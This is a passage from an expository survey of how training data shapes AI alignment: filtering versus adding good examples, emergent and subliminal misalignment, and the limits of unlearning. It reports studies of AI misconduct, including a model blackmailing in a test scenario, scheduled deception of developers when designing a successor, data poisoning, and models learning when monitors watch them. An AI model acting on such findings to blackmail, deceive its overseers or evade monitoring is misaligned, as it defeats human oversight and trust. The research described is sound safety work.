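Stories can influence this because a pretrained model works by prediction. If a text says that the speaker is an AI assistant about to be shut down, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, and it learned that from whatever its corpus contained about AI. Tice and colleagues call the resulting spread of good and bad behaviour an alignment prior. In a given situation, it comes down to one probability:

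P(misaligned action | the character is an AI assistant, the situation)

If most of the AI systems described in the training corpus scheme against people, a model trained on it may be likely to do the same, and writing about the danger would then help cause it. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, wrote about this idea in 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment".

### Four models with different reading

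Tice and colleagues tested the idea on four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on about 50 billion more. The baseline used ordinary data and had the same pretraining as the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about AI from the second model's data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary data, showing AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

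The filter was a blocklist. It flagged any document that contained a term like "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF" (a post-training method), or that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a hostile word, such as "kills". The researchers wanted it to catch all 230 examples of hostile AI and similar beings in a hand-labelled sample. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.

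Much of what the word list flagged was harmless. One document was a podcast transcript advertising a networking course, in which a guest said humans would fight any equally intelligent species. The list also included "transformer", the design behind most language models, so it would presumably have caught pages about electrical equipment too.

To measure the models' tendencies, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it serve the AI's own values while appearing to follow the specification.

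For each of the 2,671 questions in the "articles" group, other language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. These included news stories, research papers and science fiction. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, which the researchers held back to check whether the effect carried over to new situations.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

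| Training data | Articles, before post-training | Textbooks, before post-training | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Badly behaved AI added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Text about AI removed, well-behaved AI added throughout | 4 | 4 | 7 |

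Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even though the model trained on those examples was also trained on all the usual hostile text. The pattern was the same on the held-back questions, so the models hadn't just memorized the right choice for each scenario.

The evidence that hostile writing about AI does harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. The blocklist removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as hostile writing, so it's unclear which removal produced the fall from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI throughout training raised the rate by only six points, and not at all on the held-back questions. Adding them late in training did much more damage.

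Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI in dangerous situations, so it learned little about how an AI should act in them. In many of their examples of good behavior, the AI considers the misaligned action and then rejects it, so a model trained on these examples learns about both the action and the refusal.

The content of the good examples mattered too. The researchers also rewrote public-domain novels, for example giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories were much less effective than documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things.

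### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The differences shrank but didn't disappear. The gap between the baseline and the filtered model fell from 14 points to 6, while the model trained on good examples stayed 25 points ahead of the baseline.

Post-training did not improve that model, and its rate rose from 9% to 13% when the researchers left out the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. They suspect this happened because the safety examples used in post-training dealt mostly with toxic language and requests for dangerous help, and rarely with an AI that deceives people or seeks power.

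The model trained throughout on extra text about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four main models before post-training, at 51%, but ended at 21%, better than both the baseline and the filtered model. The experiment with 4chan data produced a similar reversal for toxicity. The same explanation might apply here, which is that post-training can more easily suppress a behaviour the model already represents clearly.

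However, the reversal disappeared when the researchers added the text only in midtraining. That model read about a tenth as much of it and still finished at 42%, worse than the baseline. The researchers also can't explain why the first model's rate began falling early in midtraining, before any post-training, while it was still reading the same proportion of bad examples. A developer who added such text on purpose would be relying on an effect that nobody understands and that can also make the model worse.

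The benefit of good examples lasted when the researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. Each model's rate stayed roughly the same.

### How far to trust the numbers

A multiple-choice question about deception is an easy test of honesty, because the misaligned option is openly dishonest. A model might pick the right answer and still hide a mistake from its user during a long programming task. The models Tice and colleagues tested were too small to carry out such tasks, so the researchers could measure only which answers the models chose.

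The baseline's 45% is also close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% too, since the researchers averaged over both orders, and the baseline had the strongest bias toward choosing by position. That bias probably explains only part of the result. With most of the prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, and a bias of that size would account for at most about 4 of the 14 points between the baseline and the filtered model.

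The held-back questions were new, but the same model had written them in the same format and about the same worries. On a separate personality test, the good examples made little difference to broad traits such as agreeableness. The examples seem to have taught the models how to behave in the situations that AI safety researchers discuss, which is useful but narrower than good character.

Each mixture had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. Adding good examples also lowered the models' average scores across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

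The researchers also gave their questions to publicly available models, with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size, made misaligned choices 8% of the time, slightly less often than the researchers' best unfiltered model. The newer OLMo 3 did so 13% of the time. Neither had been trained on the special documents, so a model can achieve a low rate on this test without them. It is not yet known how much the documents would improve a model that already behaves this well.

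### Emergent misalignment

Training text can affect a model's honesty even if it mentions neither AI nor lying. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), this kind of training led models to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

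Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. This makes filtering by content difficult, because a harmful example and a harmless one can differ only in the request. A classifier that looked only for flawed code would treat both alike.

The teaching version isn't completely safe either. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on it still write insecure code about as often as the others. When the researchers added one line about teaching a cybersecurity class, the models also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 behaved badly on some questions when they resembled the training data. Developers who test a model only with ordinary questions could easily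 miss this.

Training data other than code can also misalign a model. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers generated wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and every dataset misaligned the model. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and is harder to filter out. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

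Some bad examples influence a model more than others. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of a bad dataset can produce a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produces only 20%. A filter could therefore remove 95% of the bad examples and still leave most of the damage if it missed the influential ones.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. One theory is that a pretrained model has already learned to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, which then appears everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) suggest why training might favour a general change over a narrow one. A model could fit a set of bad medical answers by becoming bad only at medicine,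 but becoming bad in general fits them with a lower loss and is less sensitive to small disturbances. A model can still learn the narrow change if the developer adds a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject explanations based on evil characters. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The trained model tended to give more evil answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance and how evil the answers were. The researchers also found no single direction for misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another, which contradicts part of the case for a general solution.

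*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the camps have tested their theories on different models and data, so the question is still open. If distance explains most of the effect, developers can look for problems near the subjects they trained on. If a general character is responsible, problems could appear anywhere, but developers might prevent them by strengthening a good character beforehand.

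Tice and colleagues tried something close to that prevention, and it failed. They fine-tuned all four of their main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became misaligned, and no pretraining mixture protected better than the rest. When they asked the model pretrained on good examples what it would do as ruler of the world, it recommended absolute censorship. The misaligned models also did worse on the multiple-choice questions, which is some evidence that those questions measure something real.

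### Subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment starts from examples with something wrong in them, but in the same year Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which a human reader would find nothing wrong. They told one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expressed a love of cats too, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one reply that began "Purrfect!"

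This is subliminal learning. The original explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that acquiring a trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how much a model's outputs change when its weights change. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

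step = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input. Training the student to imitate the teacher's number sequences therefore tends to move it towards the teacher in every respect, including the teacher's preference for cats. The argument fails if the two models have different starting weights, because the same shift could then have a different effect.

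Researchers have since argued about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that the models must share their starting weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which varied these conditions one by one, found that neither LoRA nor shared starting weights were necessary, and that the trait could pass between models of different sizes and designs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is most consistent between copies of the same model, but can cross between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

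A developer can't filter out such a trait by reading the data, since none of the examples mentions it, but the developer can check which model wrote them. This check matters more as developers train on more text from other models. Tice and colleagues, for instance, used six models to write their synthetic documents.

### Why dropping bad examples often fails

Post-training data looks easiest to filter because there is much less of it than pretraining data, and it also matters a great deal. Google DeepMind found in an earlier research update that most safety-relevant traits in its Gemini models come from pretraining combined with training on example answers, rather than from later stages such as reward-based training. The team warned that this might not hold for other models.

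In a June 2026 follow-up, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind asked why removing bad example answers so often fails to remove the trait. They listed seven possible reasons. For example, the filter might miss mild cases, or the trait might spread subliminally. The model might infer from the remaining answers what sort of assistant it is and behave accordingly. The prompts might never cover the relevant situation, so the model falls back on pretraining. Or pretraining might have fixed the trait too firmly for any example answers to change it.

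Researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the open OLMo project. The prompts were the same in every run, but the answers came from different sources: a larger Gemini model, two Chinese models (Kimi and GLM), or OLMo's original data, which other models had written.

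The model still blackmailed and doubted the date when it was trained on Gemini's answers, but both traits largely went away when any of the other models had written the answers. Pretraining alone therefore hadn't determined these traits, which depended on the source of the answers. Distress, however, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, whichever model had written the answers.

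Engels and Nanda then looked for the prompts responsible. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts where at least one of the two answers, Gemini's or OLMo's, mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where at least one involved role-play. They compared two ways of dealing with each group:

| Change to the group of prompts, with Gemini's answers everywhere else | Effect on the trait |
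|---|---|
| Replace Gemini's answers with OLMo's | The trait went away |
| Drop the prompts altogether | Almost none |

A filter drops the prompts, and Engels and Nanda think related behaviour from the remaining data then fills the gap. Replacing an answer shows the model what to do instead. Blackmail was especially hard to keep out. It rose when they used Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total, in which one of the models had refused a request.

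They also regard their results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the Gemini model that wrote the answers had different starting weights from the one they trained. That argument is weaker now that *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has found that the starting weights needn't match. Their other argument still holds. The trained model blackmailed more often than the model that wrote the answers but doubted the date less often, which doesn't look like simple copying.

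The work is preliminary and covers one family of models. Only blackmail comes close to the misconduct that worries safety researchers, and OLMo may have avoided it because it rarely detected the opportunity. Still, the result fits Tice and colleagues' finding that, in pretraining, adding a small amount of good text achieved more than removing a much larger amount of other text.

Two findings from autumn 2026 give further reasons not to rely on screening. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting poisoned data (data planted to corrupt a model) can strengthen its effect.

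### Broad knowledge and narrow behaviour

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. If that is right, filtering is better suited to limiting what a model knows about virology than to limiting deception.

The statement has less support than it seems to. None of the three studies it cites is about deception. It cites *Deep Ignorance* for broad knowledge. For narrow behaviours, it cites the experiment with 4chan data, which concerns toxicity, and a study of biology models. The scientific knowledge that a biology model retains after filtering isn't a behaviour in the same sense as lying.

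Other versions of the claim make different distinctions. A November 2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), contrasts complex behaviour, such as helping to develop weapons, with simpler capabilities, such as writing offensive text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that filtering out entire fields of science can build lasting safeguards, while filtering for toxicity, refusals or niche scientific topics does not. This wording is clearer, and it correctly classes the biology study as niche science. But the agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Casper helped write both the 2026 safety report and *Deep Ignorance*.

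The contrast also conflates how much filtering changes a model with how long the change lasts. *Deep Ignorance* was mainly about lasting protection against people who retrain a model. Tice and colleagues' blocklist reduced misaligned choices by 14 points before post-training and 6 points afterwards, so filtering can affect a behaviour. Whether the effect lasts depends on later training. It lasted when they trained the models on code, but training on bad advice misaligned the filtered model along with all the others.

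The best argument for the contrast comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who suggest that behaving badly, unlike helping with a weapon, requires no precise knowledge. They apply this to toxicity and to a model's willingness to attempt harmful requests. It seems to apply to simple lies too, since any model that can write a convincing liar into a story has the skill to lie. Nobody has yet tested the idea by filtering both deception and scientific knowledge out of the same model's training data.

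### What to remove, replace and keep

The harm that a document about AI does in training depends on the rest of the corpus. A story about a lying machine may do a good deal of harm if the model is trained on little else about AI, and hardly any if it is also trained on thousands of good examples. If Tice and colleagues' odd result is real, the harm can even be negative. A rule that removes a document when its expected harm exceeds its expected usefulness assumes that the harm is fixed, and a classifier that scores one story at a time can't account for the rest of the corpus.

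For most fiction and commentary about AI, adding good examples is a better first step than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues found that, with good examples already added, filtering out bad ones lowered misaligned choices from 9% to 4% before post-training and from 9% to 7% after it. They judged this gain too small to justify the trouble and the loss of useful text. A model never trained on the research on deceptive AI would also be a poor assistant to the people doing that research.

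If a developer finds that an assistant's example answers conceal mistakes, Engels and Nanda's results suggest keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with ones from a model that admits its mistakes. But a developer can't always find a model that already behaves this well.

Ordinary knowledge of lying should stay in the corpus. No one has removed it and then measured how well the model detects fraud, but filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, and the same could easily happen here. Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. That would also fit the success of documents in which an AI considers deceiving someone and decides against it.

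Some writing about AI is risky because of the knowledge it contains. A paper that describes in detail how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still make sense for such material, because the developer wants the model to lack specific facts. There are far fewer papers on monitoring than on virology. Most users would lose nothing if developers left the monitoring papers out, though an assistant with a search tool could still find them online.

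## Removing something after training

A developer who leaves the papers on monitoring out of the corpus never has to make a model forget them. But many complaints come only after training, such as when a woman asks a company to delete her address or a publisher finds a novel in a chatbot's answers. Unless the company had confined the material to a removable part of the model, it must either train a new model or try to alter the old one. Researchers call this "unlearning", and they use the same word for removing weapons knowledge and bad habits. These tasks have different goals, and a method that succeeds at one can fail completely at another.

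### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights. Suppression makes certain content less likely to reach the user. The surest way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it. Suppression takes less computation, because a developer can train the existing model a little further to avoid certain outputs, or leave the model unchanged and filter its answers.

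The right approach also depends on what the developer wants to remove. Bogen and colleagues use "observed information" for data that the model trained on directly, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". A developer can search the corpus for that number. "Latent information" is what a model can derive from such data. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can infer where Carlos will be. A developer can't search for that inference, because no document states it. Models also build up concepts, such as "Spiderman", from many sources.

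Removing data doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing the unwanted output. The image generator CommonCanvas trained only on openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs of him. Suppressing an output can also conflict with removing the data behind it. To block a woman's address, a filter usually needs some record of the address, which she may have asked the company to delete.

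### Untraining

In April 2026, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, proposed splitting the term. They start with the examples that a developer gives to the algorithm, which researchers call the forget set. Let D be all the training data, S the forget set, and S_full every example in D of the concept or behaviour that S illustrates. If A(D) is the model that results from training on D, then

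untraining aims to match A(D without S)

unlearning aims to match A(D without S_full)

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 abusive forum posts and a developer puts 100 of them in the forget set. Perfect untraining produces a model equivalent to one trained on the other 9,900, which can still generate insults about as fluently as before, while perfect unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained on none of the 10,000.

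Matching is a matter of probability, because two training runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. The usual definition of untraining borrows the inequality from differential privacy. If U is the altered model and R is any set of possible models, then

P[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without S) ∈ R] + δ

and the same must hold with U and the retrained model swapped. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how to measure closeness for unlearning.

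The two tasks differ most when the model hasn't memorized the examples. A standard score for memorization compares models trained with and without an example x:

mem(x) = P[correct on x, trained with x] − P[correct on x, trained without x]

The score is close to 1 for a phone number that appears once in the training data and the model can recite. It is close to 0 for a common insult, which a model could predict from thousands of others. If every example in the forget set scores near 0 and has little effect on other examples, the developer should untrain the model by leaving it as it is, but would have to change the model a great deal to unlearn the behaviour.

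Confusing the tasks has practical consequences. Triantafillou and colleagues cite an experiment on corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. They also acknowledge that their definition of unlearning is limited because it requires a set S_full that somebody could in principle identify, and general abilities may have no such set. The planning and troubleshooting skills behind a weapons project seem to be abilities of this kind.

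### Is it enough not to answer?

Two months later, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argued that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and should reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. Triantafillou and colleagues call this *untraining*. The two papers draw much the same distinction but use "unlearning" for opposite sides of it. Until the field settles on one usage, readers have to check which model a paper uses as its standard of success to know which meaning it intends.

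Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a model has forgotten enough if it never produces the unwanted answer. In many products the main danger is that a user will see private data or unsafe instructions, so preventing that may be sufficient. They accept this where the goal is only to control outputs, but reply that a model that doesn't produce the material on the test prompts can still do so when someone rephrases a question or trains the model a little further.

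They also point to abilities that remain after the examples are suppressed. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. Under their definition of unlearning, the company must also remove that improvement, unless a model retrained without the solutions would have it too.

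Whether suppression is enough depends on who is complaining. A hosted model that reliably withholds her address gives a woman in hiding most of what she needs, but the firm whose solutions the company took gains almost nothing when the model refuses to recite them. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, also concludes that suppression may be sufficient in many commercial products. Suppression is a much weaker answer for open-weight models.

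### Five requests about one model

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and receives a request about each of the five kinds of data:

| Request | What success would mean | How to test it | Would retraining without the flagged documents work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a woman's address | Her data no longer affects the weights, and the model doesn't reveal the address | Look for traces of her records; ask for the address in many ways | Yes for the deletion, if the developer finds every copy; usually for the output |
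| Stop copying a novel | The model can't continue the text but can still discuss the book | Measure the probability of exact continuations; ask about the plot | Mostly, though quotations elsewhere may remain |
| Remove weapons knowledge | The model can't help, even after an outsider retrains it | Ask new questions, before and after further training | Only if the flagged documents cover nearly the whole subject |
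| Stop the slurs | The model doesn't abuse people but still recognises abuse | Provoke it; also have it moderate a forum | Partly, and it may get worse at recognising abuse |
| Stop deceptive habits | The model is honest even when lying would help it | Put it in unfamiliar situations where lying pays | Unreliably, because other data can produce the same habit |

The woman's request combines two wishes. If she objects that the company used her data without a legal basis, retraining the model without that data largely resolves her objection, and the right to erasure covers such data. But retraining may not help if she fears exposure, because a model trained without her records can still make correct guesses about her from what it learned about similar people.

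The hard part of removing the novel is finding its text. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) traced songs and books through training data and found parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one collection. Elsewhere, the words appeared in a computer program, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Some lyrics from a song by The Weeknd appeared in a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

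Jha and colleagues then tried to make six models forget 50 works each. They counted a passage as extractable if, given 100 characters, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. One unlearning method, using forget sets assembled with ordinary search tools, cut extractable passages by about 21% in the chosen works and by 23–26% in works no one had asked to remove. When the researchers instead supplied the exact passages they would test, the method cut extractable passages by 99.4% in the chosen works and 86% in the others. Another method, using the searched text, suppressed far more of the chosen works but also about four-fifths of the others. No combination they tried removed only the requested material.

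Retraining isn't a perfect remedy for copying either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted every training text that shared a run of words with certain passages, then trained a new model. The new model still completed some of the passages exactly, because shorter fragments remained or the wording was easy to predict. Bogen and colleagues warn against using such a result in court as proof that a company's model didn't copy a particular plaintiff's book, since adaptations and stray copies of the book may still be in the data.

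To remove weapons knowledge from a model, the developer has to decide what counts as weapons knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, but a model without high-school chemistry would be a poor one. Retraining gives a clean result only after that decision has been made, so the filtering experiments with biology text are a better guide to the value of retraining than the definition of unlearning is.

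Slurs and deceptive habits are poor candidates for untraining because many different texts can produce them. Engels and Nanda's Gemini model still blackmailed after they dropped the prompts most closely linked to blackmail, and perfectly untraining those prompts would only reproduce that model. Deliberately planted behaviour can also survive. Yoon and colleagues describe tests in which unlearning methods often failed to remove behaviour caused by poisoned examples, even when researchers gave the methods every poisoned example.

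### Good tests in the wrong place

After removal, a model may be unable to quote a text but still able to explain and use everything in it. This result is close to ideal for a novel, because readers may discuss a plot freely, but it is a failure for a virology paper. A developer who tested both only by measuring copied words would count both removals as successes.

Even for a novel, counting copied words isn't always enough to tell whether removal worked. Under EU law, copying a work's plot structure or characters closely enough can infringe copyright without any shared sentences. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) fine-tuned small Llama models on translated Dutch literature, applied an unlearning method, and had another language model compare the outputs with the books. Similarity fell substantially, but traces of the books' style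 remained. The models had resembled the books somewhat even before fine-tuning, so zero similarity would be the wrong target. Legal experts have not yet checked whether the automated scores match what a court would decide.

Membership inference is a standard privacy test for estimating whether a record was in the training data. It suits the woman's request, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that it can be falsely reassuring about dangerous knowledge. The test may find no sign of the flagged papers even though the model retains knowledge of the subject from other papers.

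A very low score can also mislead. Many tests count how many words of the correct answer a model still produces, and a lower count is considered better. A model retrained without the data would often get some of those words right from general knowledge. A model that refuses every question scores zero, so it appears better than the retrained model, which the developer was trying to match.

Attacks can err in the other direction. Ren and colleagues describe one that adjusts the numerical form of a prompt until the model produces a chosen answer, and it can work even when that text was not in the training data. An auditor who used it to look for the woman's address might "find" the address in a model that was never trained on it.

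Some developers try to remove knowledge from a model without using the original documents. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that when researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, a machine-written textbook about the novels worked better than excerpts from them. This is useful for removing a subject, but it can't count as deleting training data, because the textbook was never in the corpus.

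### How well removal holds up

The most direct unlearning method reverses training, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Ren and colleagues classify it as an attempt at removal but judge that in practice it mostly suppresses the knowledge. In one experiment they cite, researchers added specially chosen character strings to the questions and recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In another, researchers paired a question about the supposedly forgotten material with an ordinary one, and the model failed at both. It had apparently learned to treat the forbidden subject as a signal to answer badly, which means it could still recognise the subject.

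Later training can also undo the removal. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites many studies in which models recovered forgotten knowledge after modest extra training, and *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) warns that passing a test of outputs doesn't guarantee robust forgetting.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why even flawless behaviour is weak evidence of removal. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost identical. The bilingual model now seemed to have forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model, because its weights had kept something that its outputs didn't show.

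A model that started with random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest suppressing the unwanted ability, then training a new model on the suppressed model's outputs. A version that needs less computing damages the old weights with random noise and repairs them by imitation. At its strongest, this version matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing and labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data. The models had only about 100 million parameters. If the computing ratio held for Beam, this method would still need 2.4 to 3.2 million GPU-hours.

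Newer methods try to make lasting edits that take little compute. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted recovery better than common alternatives but fell short of retraining. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) report a larger improvement for a method they tested on both knowledge and habits. They found that the usual methods mostly alter parts of the model's representation that dangerous text shares with ordinary text, such as the general idea of a virus. This damages other abilities, and the same parts are the first to be restored when an attacker retrains the model. RepSelect weakens the changes to those shared parts and concentrates on what is specific to the unwanted text.

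When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, an unaltered Llama model answered 51.7% of hazardous biology questions correctly. It answered 51.1% correctly after one widely used unlearning method and 0.1% after RepSelect. RepSelect also resisted retraining best on all five datasets, which covered biology, hacking, facts about real people, answers about cruelty to animals, and flattery. However, the attackers retrained on only a few hundred examples per dataset, far less text than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood.

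The older methods failed in different ways on knowledge and habits. On the Llama model, they hardly reduced hazardous knowledge within the side effects the researchers allowed. They did reduce the cruel answers, but retraining brought those back completely. Removing habits also required an extra step. Because a model's worst behaviour is normally hidden, Sondej and colleagues first trained the model briefly to misbehave so that the algorithm could identify what to remove. Skipping this step made no difference for biology and hacking but lost 14–66% of the benefit on the other three datasets.

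The measure used to test RepSelect also suits some removal requests better than others. For cruelty to animals, RepSelect cut the probability of each token in a harmful answer by about 13% after retraining. Over 50 tokens, the probability of that exact answer falls to 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of what it was. That would reassure a novelist concerned with particular words, but it is less reassuring about cruelty, because the model can give an equally cruel answer in other words.

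## What a shared label costs and what it saves

Unlearning is unreliable, so developers have good reason to remove risky text before training. But they can't remove everything suspicious, because each deletion also loses some useful text. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, tested two thresholds for filtering out hateful and sexual sentences. The strict threshold removed 29–35% of the text and the lenient one 5.5–7.3%. Small test models generally did better after the strict filtering, but *Dolma* used the lenient threshold to keep a minimum number of tokens. A developer with such a minimum has to decide which documents are most worth deleting, and a single harm score can be a poor way to choose them.

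### An invented example

Suppose a corpus contains three pools of risky documents: personal data, weapons knowledge and toxic text. The numbers here are invented. Each pool holds 10,000 documents, which together would cause 10,000 units of harm. The developer can delete at most 10,000 documents in total.

In the personal-data pool, every document exposes a different person, so each deletion prevents one unit of harm. The weapons documents repeat one another so much that the model learns the whole subject from any 1,001 of them. Deleting them prevents no harm until 9,000 are gone, and then it prevents all 10,000 units. In the toxic pool, each of the first 5,000 deletions prevents one unit. The rest prevent none, because the model would learn the remaining rudeness from ordinary text.

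Documents in each pool cause one unit of harm on average. A classifier that scored documents by average harm would give all 30,000 the same score, so a developer relying on it would have no reason to favour one pool over another.

| How the developer uses 10,000 deletions | Personal data: harm prevented | Weapons: harm prevented | Toxic: harm prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third in each pool | 3,333 | 0 | 3,333 | about 6,667 |
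| 5,000 personal, 5,000 toxic | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 9,000 weapons, 1,000 personal | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 11,000 |

The even split wastes a third of its deletions, because the 6,667 weapons documents that remain are more than enough for a model to learn the subject. If all three pools behaved like the personal-data pool, every split would prevent 10,000 units and using a single score would do no harm.

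More generally, let s_i(n) be the harm that the developer prevents by deleting n documents from pool i. The best plan makes

s₁(n₁) + s₂(n₂) + s₃(n₃)

as large as possible without exceeding the total number of deletions. If each further deletion in a pool prevents no more harm than the one before, the developer can work step by step, always deleting from the pool where the next deletion helps most. That method fails for the weapons pool. The first 8,999 deletions there achieve nothing, so a developer working step by step would never start. It has to compare whole plans instead.

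A small change can then reduce the best number of weapons deletions from 9,000 to zero. This happens if only 8,999 deletions are available instead of 10,000, or if the weapons filter can find only 85% of the documents in its pool. A developer that measured only its average recall across all three pools might never notice the weapons filter's low recall.

Real pools don't fit these patterns as neatly. The filtered medical model in *DETER* caught up after very little of the missing text, which resembles the weapons pool. But in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, a far broader filter added fairly little to the effect of a narrow one, which looks more like the toxic pool. Developers therefore have to measure how harm falls as they delete more data, because they can't infer it from the category's name.

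Legal duties can't be counted in this sum. The best plan leaves 9,000 personal-data documents in the corpus. If one of them contains the address of a woman with a valid claim to erasure, the company can't refuse on the grounds that it prevented more harm by deleting virology papers. Adding up units assumes that sparing one person can make up for harming another, and a right to erasure exists partly to rule that out.

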